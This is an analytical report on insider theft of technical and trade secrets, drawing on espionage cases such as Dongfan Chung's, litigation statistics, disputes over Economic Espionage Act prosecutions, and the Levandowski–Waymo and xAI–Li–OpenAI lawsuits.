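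Cavanagh volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in December 1984 and was arrested on the 18th of that month. He fits the pattern of the 1980s, when many volunteers failed almost at once. A count of spies is not a count of successful thefts, because it gives a man caught within weeks the same weight as one who spied for decades.

Gowadia volunteered in December 1999 and remained free for almost six years, until October 2005. Herbig notes that, according to court documents, he named eight countries to which he passed or tried to pass information. The documents identify six of them: China, Israel, Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Liechtenstein. It is not public whether all his contacts were officials, and some may have been private businessmen. With so many recipients, loyalty to any one country is unlikely to explain everything he did. His case also shows a limit of watching employees, since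 a consultant has no single employer to notice a change in his work.

### Dongfan Chung

Much more is known about Chung, because a federal court set out the evidence in detail when it ruled on his appeal. According to Judge Graber's opinion for the court, *United States v. Chung* (2011), Chung was an engineer who was born in China in 1936 and became an American citizen in 1972. He worked for many years at Rockwell, whose space division Boeing bought in 1996. He mainly analysed stresses on the forward fuselage of the space shuttle. He held a secret clearance from 1973 until 2002, according to the trial court's opinion, *U.S. v. Chung*.

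In the earliest letter in the record, from 1979, Chung told a professor in Harbin that he had sent some course materials, a book and magazine articles, none of them secret, and that he wished to contribute to China's "Four Modernizations", the country's programme of economic and technical development. By 1985 he was discussing what to bring on a visit to China with a manager at a state aviation trading company. The manager wanted to know about aircraft and helicopters. Chung also offered information on the shuttle, though he acknowledged that it was "classified as secret". During the visit, an aircraft factory gave him a "tasking list" of the information it wanted. He later sent answers to questions left over from the trip, and in another letter he mentioned sending 27 manuals, including structural manuals from Rockwell's bomber division.

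From 1986 to 1988 Chung received letters from Gu Weihao, a senior official in China's aviation industry. In 1987 Gu asked for help with an airliner design and the space shuttle, offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou and suggested cover stories for it, including one in which an art academy would invite Chung's wife and he would accompany her. Gu recommended sending information through Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval defence contractor, because this channel was "much safer than others".

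The written requests stop in 1988, and Gu said in 1992 that he had retired. Chung still hosted him in the United States and wrote to him occasionally, but the contents of the later letters are unknown. In 2001 Chung gave presentations on the shuttle in China. Just before another trip in 2002, he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He used correction fluid on more than a third of them to hide details such as the user name and the time of printing. One specification had Mak's name and telephone numbers written on it.

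Chung retired in September 2002, but Boeing brought him back as a contractor the next year to help evaluate the crash of the shuttle Columbia. His journal for early 2003 records 21 sessions at home in which he entered and organised the specifications. He downloaded more that autumn and flew to China in December.

#### How the FBI found him

The investigation of Mak led the FBI to Chung. In October 2005 agents searched Mak's home and found Chung's contact details in several address books. When they searched again in June 2006, they found Gu's 1987 letter to Chung and a tasking list about aviation technology. Mak had no access to such technology, so the FBI suspected that the list was meant for Chung.

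Agents then watched Chung's house and went through his rubbish. In August and September 2006 they found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents hidden inside Chinese-language newspapers. On 11 September he agreed to a search of his home. It held about 300,000 pages of Boeing and Rockwell documents, about 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house. Many of the documents were about the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter.

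A judge convicted a former Boeing engineer in July 2009 after a trial without a jury, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009). The convictions were for six counts of economic espionage, and for conspiracy, acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents. He received 188 months in prison, or nearly 16 years.

#### What the court could prove

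The documented contacts run for 27 years, from the letter of 1979 to the search of 2006, and the early ones involved nothing confidential. The case is nevertheless often told as decades of theft, and the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* describes the engineer as China's agent for more than three decades. Herbig dates the case from 1979, which puts him in her first group, but he would be in the second if she had started from the exchanges of 1985. She also lists him as a recruit, although he offered more than the trading company had asked for.

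The statute of limitations further limited the case to what Chung did after 6 February 2003. No direct evidence showed that he delivered the shuttle specifications to anyone, or what he did in China that December. The economic espionage counts were for possessing trade secrets with the intent to benefit China, and prosecutors identified such secrets in only six of the documents. Four concerned an antenna that NASA decided not to put on the shuttle, and two concerned the Delta IV. Chung took home 300,000 pages, but how much of that material reached China is unknown.

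Graber upheld the convictions, reasoning that a judge could infer Chung's purpose from his history, because he had supplied similar material in the 1980s and was still downloading and indexing such material in 2003. She found too little evidence that he was still conspiring with Gu by then, since Gu had last asked for information in 1988, but enough evidence of a continuing conspiracy with Mak.

Chung said that he had kept the documents to write a book, but his own testimony was the only evidence for this. The letters suggest divided loyalties instead. He wrote of contributing to China, and Gu praised his wish to serve "your country". The only rewards mentioned in Gu's letters are a small present and travel expenses. This is consistent with Herbig's finding that people with this motive often took no money, though a spy and a handler might not mention payment in their letters even if there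 was any.

### What employers and vetting missed

Boeing had ordinary security controls. Guards checked identification at the entrance, and the company reserved the right to search bags and cars. It trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and made them sign confidentiality agreements. These measures were reasonable under the legal definition of a trade secret, but hundreds of thousands of pages still ended up in an employee's house. Engineers could take work home for a short time, so anyone leaving with a folder had an innocent explanation, and guards at the gate could not tell whether a folder taken home last month had been returned.

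Like Chung, 138 of the 209 people in the database held a clearance when they began to spy. This figure doesn't measure how well vetting works, partly because it leaves out the applicants whom vetting turned away. But it does show that a clearance is weak evidence that any one person is trustworthy, especially years after it was granted. The share of spies without a clearance has grown, to 43% of those who began after 1990. Vetting clearance holders would not have covered these spies, many of whom relied on an accomplice who had access, while others passed on unclassified information.

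Vetting is difficult partly because it depends on what people disclose. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii, had a top secret clearance that required him to report contacts with foreign nationals. He was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passing her classified information. On the forms, he used a masculine version of her name, which hid both the affair and her identity.

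Colleagues might notice more than a form records, but they seldom report it. In a 1994 PERSEREC poll, the public split evenly on whether someone who saw a breach of security rules should report it at once or first try to talk the offender out of it. Herbig quotes PERSEREC's assessment that reporting by people with clearances was extremely low.

The FBI uncovered other cases in the defence industry. John Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, retired early in 1989, unhappy with the terms, and took classified documents on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes. His theft resembles those of the departing employees in CERT's file, except that he kept the material for years. He then offered it for $100,000 to people working in an FBI sting. In 1985 Randy Jeffries took classified pages home from a facility that had lied to government auditors about its security procedures. The FBI saw him visit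 the Soviet Military Office, and its agents caught him by posing as Soviet buyers.

Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each of Herbig's periods. Her categories do not show how many of the tips came from employers, and she warns that public accounts of detection can be vague or doctored to protect sources. There is therefore no firm figure for how often defence companies catch their own spies. In Chung's case, the lead did not come from the company's controls.

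Mak's address books, found in the search of his home that exposed Chung, also contained the name of Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in Louisiana who was collecting information for China. The FBI followed Kuo and found that Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, was selling him information. Agents arrested Kuo at the home of James Fondren, a Defense Department official, which led them to investigate Fondren too. Kuo and Bergersen pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Fondren. Tracing contacts can uncover people whom years of vetting missed, but only if they are linked to somebody already under suspicion. An engineer who dealt directly with a buyer and had no such link would have been much harder to find.

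## Trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions

PERSEREC's database leaves out engineers who take designs to local competitors. If such a theft leaves any public record, it is usually a civil lawsuit. Plaintiffs filed more than 1,500 trade-secret lawsuits in US federal courts in 2025, whereas federal prosecutors brought about eight cases a year under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. Lawsuits therefore give a much larger sample of ordinary commercial theft, but most contain only accusations.

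### Who gets sued

Almeling, Snyder and three other litigators at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers published the first statistical study of trade secret cases in federal courts, *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (2010). They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for trial court opinions that used the phrase "trade secret" at least three times. They read a random quarter of the 4,162 opinions from 1950 to 2007 and all 482 from 2008. After discarding those that did not decide a substantive question of trade secret law, they had 273 cases from the earlier period and 121 from 2008. They coded each case for 28 features, including the type of secret and who was accused.

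Two of the lawyers reviewed a tenth of the randomly selected cases to check the coding. Their agreement averaged 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That counts as moderate agreement, so small differences between categories may not be meaningful.

The accused was a current or former employee, or someone an employee had helped, in 52% of the earlier cases and 59% of those from 2008. The accused was a business partner in 40% and 31%, respectively. An unrelated third party was involved in 8 of the 273 earlier cases and 10 of the 121 later ones. Overall, the accused was an employee or a partner in over 85% of cases. A blog post, *O'Melveny & Myers' Trade Secret Litigation Studies* (2011), gives 90%, perhaps because someone added the two categories, which double-counts cases involving both.

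Neither category matches insider theft exactly. The employee category includes cases where a company is sued after hiring a rival's engineer, whether or not it wanted the engineer's files. The partner category covers customers, suppliers, distributors, licensees and joint ventures. Some of these partners are insiders by CERT's definition because they had authorised access, but a supplier that keeps using a customer's drawings after the contract ends has little in common with an engineer who copies drawings before resigning. The employee share is the better guide to the thefts that concern most security teams.

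The accused was an employee in 78% of state trade-secret cases, compared with 53% of federal ones, according to *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011). The lawyers who studied the federal cases also went through 2,077 state appeal decisions from 1995 to 2009 and coded 358 of them. The accused was an employee or a partner in 93% of the state cases, so about 15% involved a partner but no employee.

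The difference probably comes from the rules on which court can hear a case. Before 2016, a trade secret suit usually reached federal court because the two sides came from different states or the suit included a federal claim, such as one over a patent. Employees tend to live in the same state as their employer, while two companies in a dispute often come from different states. Almeling and colleagues suggest this explanation and also point to the larger sums at stake in federal cases. The state figure is therefore probably closer to the typical lawsuit, although it covers only disputes that someone appealed.

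Almeling and colleagues also conclude that worries about thefts by strangers "may be overblown", and question the money firms spend on preventing them. This doesn't follow from the data, which are good evidence that most people sued over trade secrets are known to the owner but weak evidence about who steals them. An owner can sue only a defendant it can identify, and an engineer who resigned last month is much easier to identify than a hacker abroad. Foreign hackers may also ignore a US judgment, which gives the owner less reason to sue them.

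### What the lawsuits are about

Many of these cases do not involve technology. The table below compares the federal decisions with 486 later federal cases that Levine and Seaman (2018) coded in *The DTSA at One*, all from the first year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Cases can appear in more than one row.

| Information at issue | Decisions, 1950–2007 (273) | Decisions, 2008 (121) | Complaints, 2016–17 (486) |
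|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lists and customer information | 32% | 31% | 58% |
| Internal business information | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| Technical information and know-how | 46% | 35% | 39% |
| Software | 11% | 10% | 22% |
| Formulas | 4% | 9% | 8% |

Levine and Seaman worked mainly from complaints, in which plaintiffs set out their accusations, while Almeling and colleagues worked from judges' opinions. A plaintiff has good reason to list everything that might be missing, but a judge may need to discuss only one or two items. That could explain why several of the shares are so much higher in the last column. All three sets still include many cases about customers and prices, so the number of lawsuits overstates how often firms allege that somebody took their technology.

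In the later cases, too, the typical defendant was a former employee. Consistent with this, plaintiffs alleged a breach of contract in 70% of them, a claim they could not make against a stranger. The law's sponsors first promoted it as a response to foreign cyberespionage, but closer to its passage they emphasised "rogue employees" and the inefficiency of suing under state law. Levine and Seaman think the early cases suggest that the law has done less than its sponsors predicted, particularly about foreign hackers.

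Complaints are a poor source on what defendants did. Levine and Seaman tried to record whether each defendant had acquired, disclosed or used the secret, which would have helped to distinguish an engineer who kept files from one who used them to build a product. They gave up because so many plaintiffs alleged all three in standard wording. They did not code outcomes either, since most of the cases were still pending or had ended before judgment. They knew of only one jury verdict under the new law in its first year, for $500,000.

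### Growth in federal filings

Lex Machina (2026), a legal analytics company owned by LexisNexis, counted more than 1,500 new trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, the most it has recorded. That was roughly 20% more than in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *Leading Practitioners Break Down Record Surge in Trade Secret Litigation*.

Law360's *Littler, Ogletree Pace Firms as Trade Secret Suits Hold Steady* reports that Lex Machina's earlier counts rose from about 1,100 a year between 2010 and 2016 to about 1,400 from 2017. Filings then dipped during the pandemic. The record year was only about 7% above the 2017 level, and much of the increase since 2024 was a recovery from that dip.

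The jump in 2017 followed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gave trade-secret owners a new basis for suing in federal court. Levine and Seaman found that 128 of their 486 cases (26%) apparently could not have been brought there without it. If those owners would otherwise have sued in state court, the Act alone added 128 cases a year to the federal count, more than 40% of the rise of about 300. Federal filings can therefore rise even when theft is no more frequent.

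Earlier growth is also hard to interpret. Almeling and colleagues counted written federal court opinions about trade secrets and found that the number doubled between 1988 and 1995 and again by 2004, growth they called exponential. More theft would produce more opinions, but so would better-known laws, more valuable secrets or more lawyers who specialise in the field. In state appeal courts, over a shorter period, they found modest, linear growth.

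Lex Machina includes a case if the pleadings contain at least one claim of trade secret misappropriation under federal, state or common law. The 1,500 therefore include disputes between companies and disputes over customer lists, which makes the total too broad a measure of insider theft. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out cases filed only in state courts.

### Weak claims and silent firms

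An employer can benefit from suing a departing engineer's start-up even if nobody stole anything, because the suit may scare off the start-up's investors and customers and will cost it money. In a 2017 survey of intellectual property lawyers cited by Levine and Seaman, the median cost of a trade secret case was $400,000 when less than $1 million was at stake, and over $1.6 million when more than $25 million was at stake. A large company can treat $400,000 as a business expense, but a start-up may not survive it.

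The plaintiff can also keep the accusation vague. Levine and Seaman cite two trade secret lawyers, Charles Graves and Brian Range, who say that plaintiffs rarely identify the secrets precisely unless a court orders them to, and that the vagueness is deliberate. A defendant who doesn't know exactly what the alleged secret is will struggle to show that it was public. Some vagueness is innocent, though, because complaints are public and a full description would reveal the secret.

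Before the 2016 Act passed, a group of law professors, including Levine and Seaman, warned that letting courts seize property without first hearing the defendant could harm small businesses. They feared that "trade secret trolls" would send threatening letters and collect settlements from firms unable to fight. If such trolls exist, they would be hard to count, because firms that pay after receiving a letter don't appear in court records. Congress narrowed the seizure provision in response to such objections.

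Many trade-secret claims appear to fail. Accused parties won more than half of the federal summary judgment decisions (rulings made without a trial) that Almeling and colleagues coded. In the state appeals, they won 57% of cases and owners won 41%. But an owner can lose even if the accused did copy the files, because the information was not secret or the owner had done too little to protect it. In the federal study, confidentiality agreements with employees and with third parties were the two precautions significantly associated with a court finding that the owner had taken reasonable measures.

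Trade-secret owners sometimes did better against employees than against partners. In the federal cases, they were twice as likely to win a preliminary order, such as a temporary ban on using the files, when they sued an employee. In the state appeals, they won 42% of cases against employees and 34% of those against partners. This may be because an employer can often produce a download log and a signed agreement, whereas two companies that worked together may honestly disagree about what each was allowed to use.

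Lex Machina estimates that about 65% of the trade-secret cases resolved between 2023 and 2025 probably settled. That rate is substantially lower than in many other kinds of federal civil case, but it still means that most lawsuits end without a finding on whether a theft occurred. The cases that went to trial took a median of 1,124 days, or just over three years, to get there. Between 2023 and 2025, juries awarded more than $716 million in actual damages and $510 million in punitive damages. Those awards come from the few disputes that both sides thought worth taking through trial, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary theft.

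Court records probably omit more thefts than they contain false claims, although nobody has counted either. A firm that discovers a theft worth $200,000 has little reason to spend $400,000 on a lawsuit. Many employment contracts also require arbitration, which is private and normally leaves no public record. Even a firm that can afford to sue may prefer to settle privately rather than risk exposing the secret further. Almeling and colleagues acknowledge such gaps and present their figures only as statistics about judicial decisions.

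The two errors affect different kinds of case. Firms are most likely to bring weak claims when the defendant is a competitor they want to slow down, which inflates the number of employees who appear to have stolen for a rival. Firms are most likely to stay silent when the loss is small, when they can recover their files quietly, or when they never identify the thief. Subtracting a fixed percentage for weak claims and adding another for silence would therefore leave the mix of cases as distorted as before.

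### Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act

When Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996, much of the concern was about foreign governments and hackers. But according to Almeling and colleagues, the House of Representatives' report on the bill also recognised that the thief was often someone the company trusted, such as an employee, retiree, contractor or supplier.

Prosecutors have used the Act sparingly. Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, analysed its use in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021). According to its publisher, the Committee of 100, the study covered all the cases charged from 1996 to 2020 that could be identified in the federal courts' electronic records. There were 190 such cases against 276 people, an average of about eight cases and 11 defendants a year. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*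 uses a smaller set of about 124 prosecutions. On either count, the federal courts receive more than 100 civil suits for each prosecution under the Act.

Prosecutors therefore choose very few cases from a large pool, and their choices affect the statistics more than employers' choices do in civil cases. Because they have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, they will favour thefts with clear digital evidence. If their superiors have made foreign espionage a priority, they will also favour thefts with a foreign buyer. Neither preference would be improper, but both make the defendants unrepresentative of thieves in general.

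Kim's total combines the Act's two crimes, general trade-secret theft and economic espionage for a foreign government, so it is not a count of espionage cases alone. A case's category can also change as it proceeds. A count of economic espionage convictions would have included Linwei Ding in the spring of 2026 but not after the judge's ruling in August. A count of charges would include him under both crimes throughout.

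### The dispute over Chinese defendants

Kim's first study, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2017), used a random sample of 136 cases against 187 people charged between 1997 and 2015. Most of the defendants charged since 2009 were of Asian heritage. Samson's *Asians Are Most Likely to Be Accused of Spying in the U.S.* gives the share as 62%. According to the Committee of 100, the 2021 update reported that defendants of Chinese and other Asian descent received about twice as much jail time as those with Western names, and that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicise a case if the defendant's name was Asian.

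The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, has a stake in the findings, and Kim took part in its leadership programme. Critics can reasonably take this into account, but the court filings are public, so anyone can check the coding against them.

The 62% could have very different explanations. US officials have described the threat from China as serious and widespread. Kim's article in the *Cardozo Law Review* quotes Christopher Wray, then FBI director, as telling senators in 2018 that almost every FBI field office was seeing professors, scientists and students used to collect intelligence. If that was right, even unprejudiced prosecutors would probably charge many Chinese defendants. If investigators instead look much harder at Chinese scientists than at others, they will catch a larger share of the thefts Chinese scientists commit than of thefts by others.

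A hypothetical example shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose that 10,000 engineers have ties to China and 90,000 do not, and that 1% of each group steals, which makes 100 thieves with ties and 900 without. If the authorities catch and charge 30% of the thieves with ties but only 3% of the others, they will charge 30 people with ties and 27 without. Engineers with ties to China would then make up 53% of the defendants but only 10% of the thieves.

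To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know how often each group steals, which they cannot learn from prosecutions. In *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know—About Economic Espionage and Being 'Chinese'*, a commentary on Kim's data, Lewis (2021) similarly says that much about the threat from China is unknown.

Sentences and acquittals provide limited evidence of bias. If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence, more cases against that group should end in dismissal or acquittal, so a higher rate of these outcomes would suggest bias. The gap in jail time is harder to interpret. It could result from harsher treatment or from more serious charges, since economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence than ordinary trade secret theft. A fair comparison would match defendants by offence, value of the secret and criminal record.

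Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, argues that Kim's study has serious flaws in its method and data, and that nationality, rather than ethnicity, is the key variable. A defendant's name doesn't show whether they are a Chinese citizen who plans to return home or an American whose grandparents emigrated. If nearly all the defendants with Chinese names were Chinese citizens, the disparity would be poor evidence of prejudice against Chinese Americans. But investigators could still be biased if they watched foreign citizens more closely than their conduct justified.

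#### Cases that were not about theft

Kim counted only charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, Gorski and Toomey (2021) object that this understates the extent to which the government has targeted people of Asian descent, because it omits an "enormous volume" of charges under other laws. Many of those charges were part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. From 2019 the programme mostly pursued academic researchers, and its charges included grant fraud, false statements and lying on visa applications.

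Rowe, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, examined the prosecutions of prominent professors under this campaign. Officials and others had called them spies, but prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. Almost all had been convicted of some crime, but a professor who hides a Chinese grant from an American funding agency has deceived the agency without necessarily stealing anything. Rowe suggests that espionage charges may be difficult to bring against academics because universities are built on sharing research. Corporate laboratories don't raise the same difficulty because they keep their work secret.

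A count of "China-related technology cases" that includes such professors will overstate both the number of thefts and the share that benefits China. Leaving them out would not settle the argument over the Economic Espionage Act itself, because that argument concerns defendants who are accused of taking secrets.

#### What the prosecutions imply about motive

If Kim is right that enforcement is biased, the prosecutions exaggerate how often people steal to benefit China, and therefore how often divided loyalties are the motive. They would under-represent thefts by people with no foreign ties who steal for a rival or start-up at home. On Mulvenon's reading, nationality is somewhat informative, but it need not indicate loyalty. A Chinese citizen working in the United States may expect to build a career in China and may find investors there, which would make China the obvious place to take a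 stolen design for entirely selfish reasons.

Neither reading justifies judging an individual by nationality. Even if Chinese citizens committed a disproportionate share of thefts, nearly all the people a firm singled out for their nationality would be innocent, because 276 defendants of all backgrounds in 24 years is very few compared with the workforce that has access to trade secrets.

The disparity in publicity may also have biased CERT's and Herbig's collections of cases. CERT found many of its cases through news reports, and Herbig relied heavily on the press for her study of American spies. If the Justice Department announces cases against people with Asian names more often, those cases are easier to find and come with more detail about foreign contacts. If both collections share some of this bias, their agreement about foreign beneficiaries is weaker confirmation than it appears.

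## Two engineers accused of taking files to a rival

Two disputes in California produced more evidence of why an engineer wanted the files than most trade-secret suits do. Anthony Levandowski, who helped build Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to stealing one document before he joined Uber. Xuechen Li worked on AI models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which accuses him of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No court has convicted Li. In both cases the former employer also sued the rival and had to explain what the rival itself had done wrong.

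### The jobs and the copying

Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and was a founding member of its self-driving project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2019), he ran the team that built the project's LiDAR, a sensor that bounces laser pulses off objects to measure their size, shape and distance. He signed three employment agreements that required him to keep Google's information confidential. But in 2012, without telling Google, he helped form a company that was developing its own LiDAR sensor. By 2015 that company was trying to sell its technology to Uber and others.

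By September 2015 Levandowski had decided to leave Google and start a self-driving company, later named Ottomotto. That autumn he began talking to Uber executives about investing in the company or buying it, and the talks intensified in December and January. Prosecutors alleged that on 11 December he downloaded about 14,000 files from the server that held the project's hardware designs, and moved them to his own laptop three days later. The files included circuit-board schematics for the LiDAR. Prosecutors also alleged that he took at least 20 files from a corporate Google Drive between October and January, including calibration instructions and a document that tracked each team's technical goals. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. Uber signed a term sheet with Ottomotto the next month and completed the purchase in August.

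xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes Li as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, hired in February 2024 to help develop and train Grok, its AI model. In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of xAI stock in two sales arranged by the company, and received the second payment on 25 July. The complaint alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

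The complaint is vague about what Li took. xAI refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's, and claims they could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. By the first hearing, he was accused of stealing the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets but does not mention them in its account of the copying. This omission matters because a rival with only the code would still have to train a model.

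### How the employers found out

Waymo got its best-known clue by accident. Waymo said that in December 2016 a component supplier copied a Waymo employee on an email apparently meant for Uber. The email had an attached drawing of a LiDAR circuit board that Waymo thought looked strikingly like its own. By then a year had passed since the main download, and Uber already owned Ottomotto. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, according to Quartz.

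xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August 2025, during a routine review of logs from security software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. The software's purpose was to detect and prevent the removal of data, but on xAI's account it only recorded this transfer.

On his last day, 1 August, Li also signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI says it trusted the certificate and let him leave without investigating further. The company has a reason to stress its trust, because it is suing Li for fraud, and a fraud claim normally requires the victim to have relied on the lie. If the allegations are true, the exit paperwork did not stop him from taking files.

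A log can show that an employee copied files, but not what the employee meant to do with them. A suspicious drawing from a rival's supplier suggests that the rival has the design. It doesn't show how the rival got it, because an engineer who has changed jobs could redraw a familiar board from memory. Waymo had both a record of the download and a reason to suspect Uber's product. When xAI sued Li, it had only the log, and it never found evidence like the drawing.

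### Waymo's suit and the guilty plea

According to Gizmodo, Uber and Levandowski maintained throughout that Waymo's secrets never reached Uber's servers and that Uber never used them in development. But William Alsup, the federal judge in the case, found in a preliminary order of May 2017 that at least some information from the files had probably made its way into Uber's LiDAR work, even if the files themselves had not. The order rested on incomplete evidence, and a jury might have disagreed.

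The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled after four days, before the jury reached a verdict. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, received $245 million in Uber equity and dropped its remaining trade-secret claims. The size of the payment is weak evidence of what technology Uber received, because a company might pay that much to end a damaging trial or to remove a threat to its self-driving programme.

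Months before the trial, Alsup had referred Levandowski's conduct to federal prosecutors. Their investigation continued after the companies settled, and in August 2019 a grand jury indicted him on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. The counts covered 26 files from the hardware server and seven from Google Drive, one file per count. Fortune's *Ex-Uber Engineer Levandowski Charged by U.S. in Waymo Case* (2019) quotes David Anderson, the US attorney in San Francisco, as saying, "All of us have the right to change jobs." Levandowski pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said he had stolen nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Google engineer indicted for stealing self-driving car secrets*.

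In a March 2020 deal, he pleaded guilty to one count and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32. That count, the last on the list, covered the document tracking each team's progress, which he had downloaded about two weeks before he resigned. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he admitted that he had downloaded thousands of project files to his own laptop while preparing to leave, and that he had taken the tracking document intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber. He also accepted that the document was a trade secret and that the loss from his theft could reasonably be put at up to $1.5 million.

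Levandowski's conviction covers one file, though the case is often summarised as the theft of 14,000. He admitted taking the others, but not that they were trade secrets or that he had meant them for Uber. The $1.5 million is an agreed estimate of the loss from his crime, while the $245 million settled a lawsuit between two companies, which partly explains why it is so much larger. An average of "losses from insider theft" would vary greatly depending on which figure was used.

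Alsup, who also handled the criminal case, called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". In August 2020 he sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo about $756,000. Transport Topics' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* reports that prosecutors had asked for 27 months and Levandowski for home confinement because of Covid-19 in prisons. Alsup postponed the start of the sentence because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of it. The pardon did not settle whether Uber had used anything he took.

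### The orders against Li

xAI wrote to Li on the day it found the log entries, demanding that he return and delete the data. He hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. According to xAI, he admitted at those meetings, and in a handwritten statement, that he had intentionally taken files and tried to hide it. These admissions would be strong evidence of copying, since he made them with his own lawyer in the room. But the account of them is xAI's, and the company does not claim that he admitted taking the files for OpenAI.

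On 18 August Li signed an agreement to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI says that he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed a week earlier, and that his lawyer said Li could not remember it. xAI says it also found accounts he had not disclosed. It sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation, unauthorised computer access and fraud.

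On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave xAI much of what it wanted in her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, return any papers and list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. Lin also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession was deleted. He could not discuss generative AI with their staff either. For an AI researcher, this was close to a temporary ban on working in the field, and xAI had a large say in when it would end.

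Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue a restraining order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, because there was a criminal investigation. Lin let Li refuse specific items on that ground and asked both sides for written arguments on whether she should compel him anyway. She set a hearing for 7 October on whether to replace the temporary order with a longer-lasting injunction. No criminal charge against Li appears to have followed.

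The investigation may also explain why Li's reasons remain unclear. An engineer who says he copied files only to keep a record of his work admits copying them, and prosecutors can still try to prove that he had another purpose. Silence is safer whether or not a person is guilty, so Li's silence should not count as evidence that he meant to help OpenAI.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself. Its central claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), was that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain xAI's secrets. xAI alleged that OpenAI targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to xAI's code, and used generous pay to entice them to steal it.

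OpenAI denied wrongdoing and asked Lin, who was handling both cases, to dismiss the suit. Its lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any of the secrets. OpenAI has also said that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI trade secrets.

xAI responded with an amended complaint, to which it attached the restraining order against Li. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thought that this strengthened the case, because Lin had already found that xAI was likely to succeed against Li. But her finding was about Li's conduct. A court can believe that an engineer took files without believing that the new employer asked for them, saw them or knew that they existed.

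Lin drew that distinction when she dismissed the suit in February 2026. At this stage, before the evidence has come in, a judge decides whether the plaintiff's factual allegations would amount to a valid claim if true. Lin held that xAI's would not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She said xAI had instead pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

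Lin gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, and OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin denied the pause, saying xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The next version of the suit focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that xAI alleged Li had discussed information connected with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI claimed OpenAI wanted this information because a forthcoming version of ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, and because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good answers.

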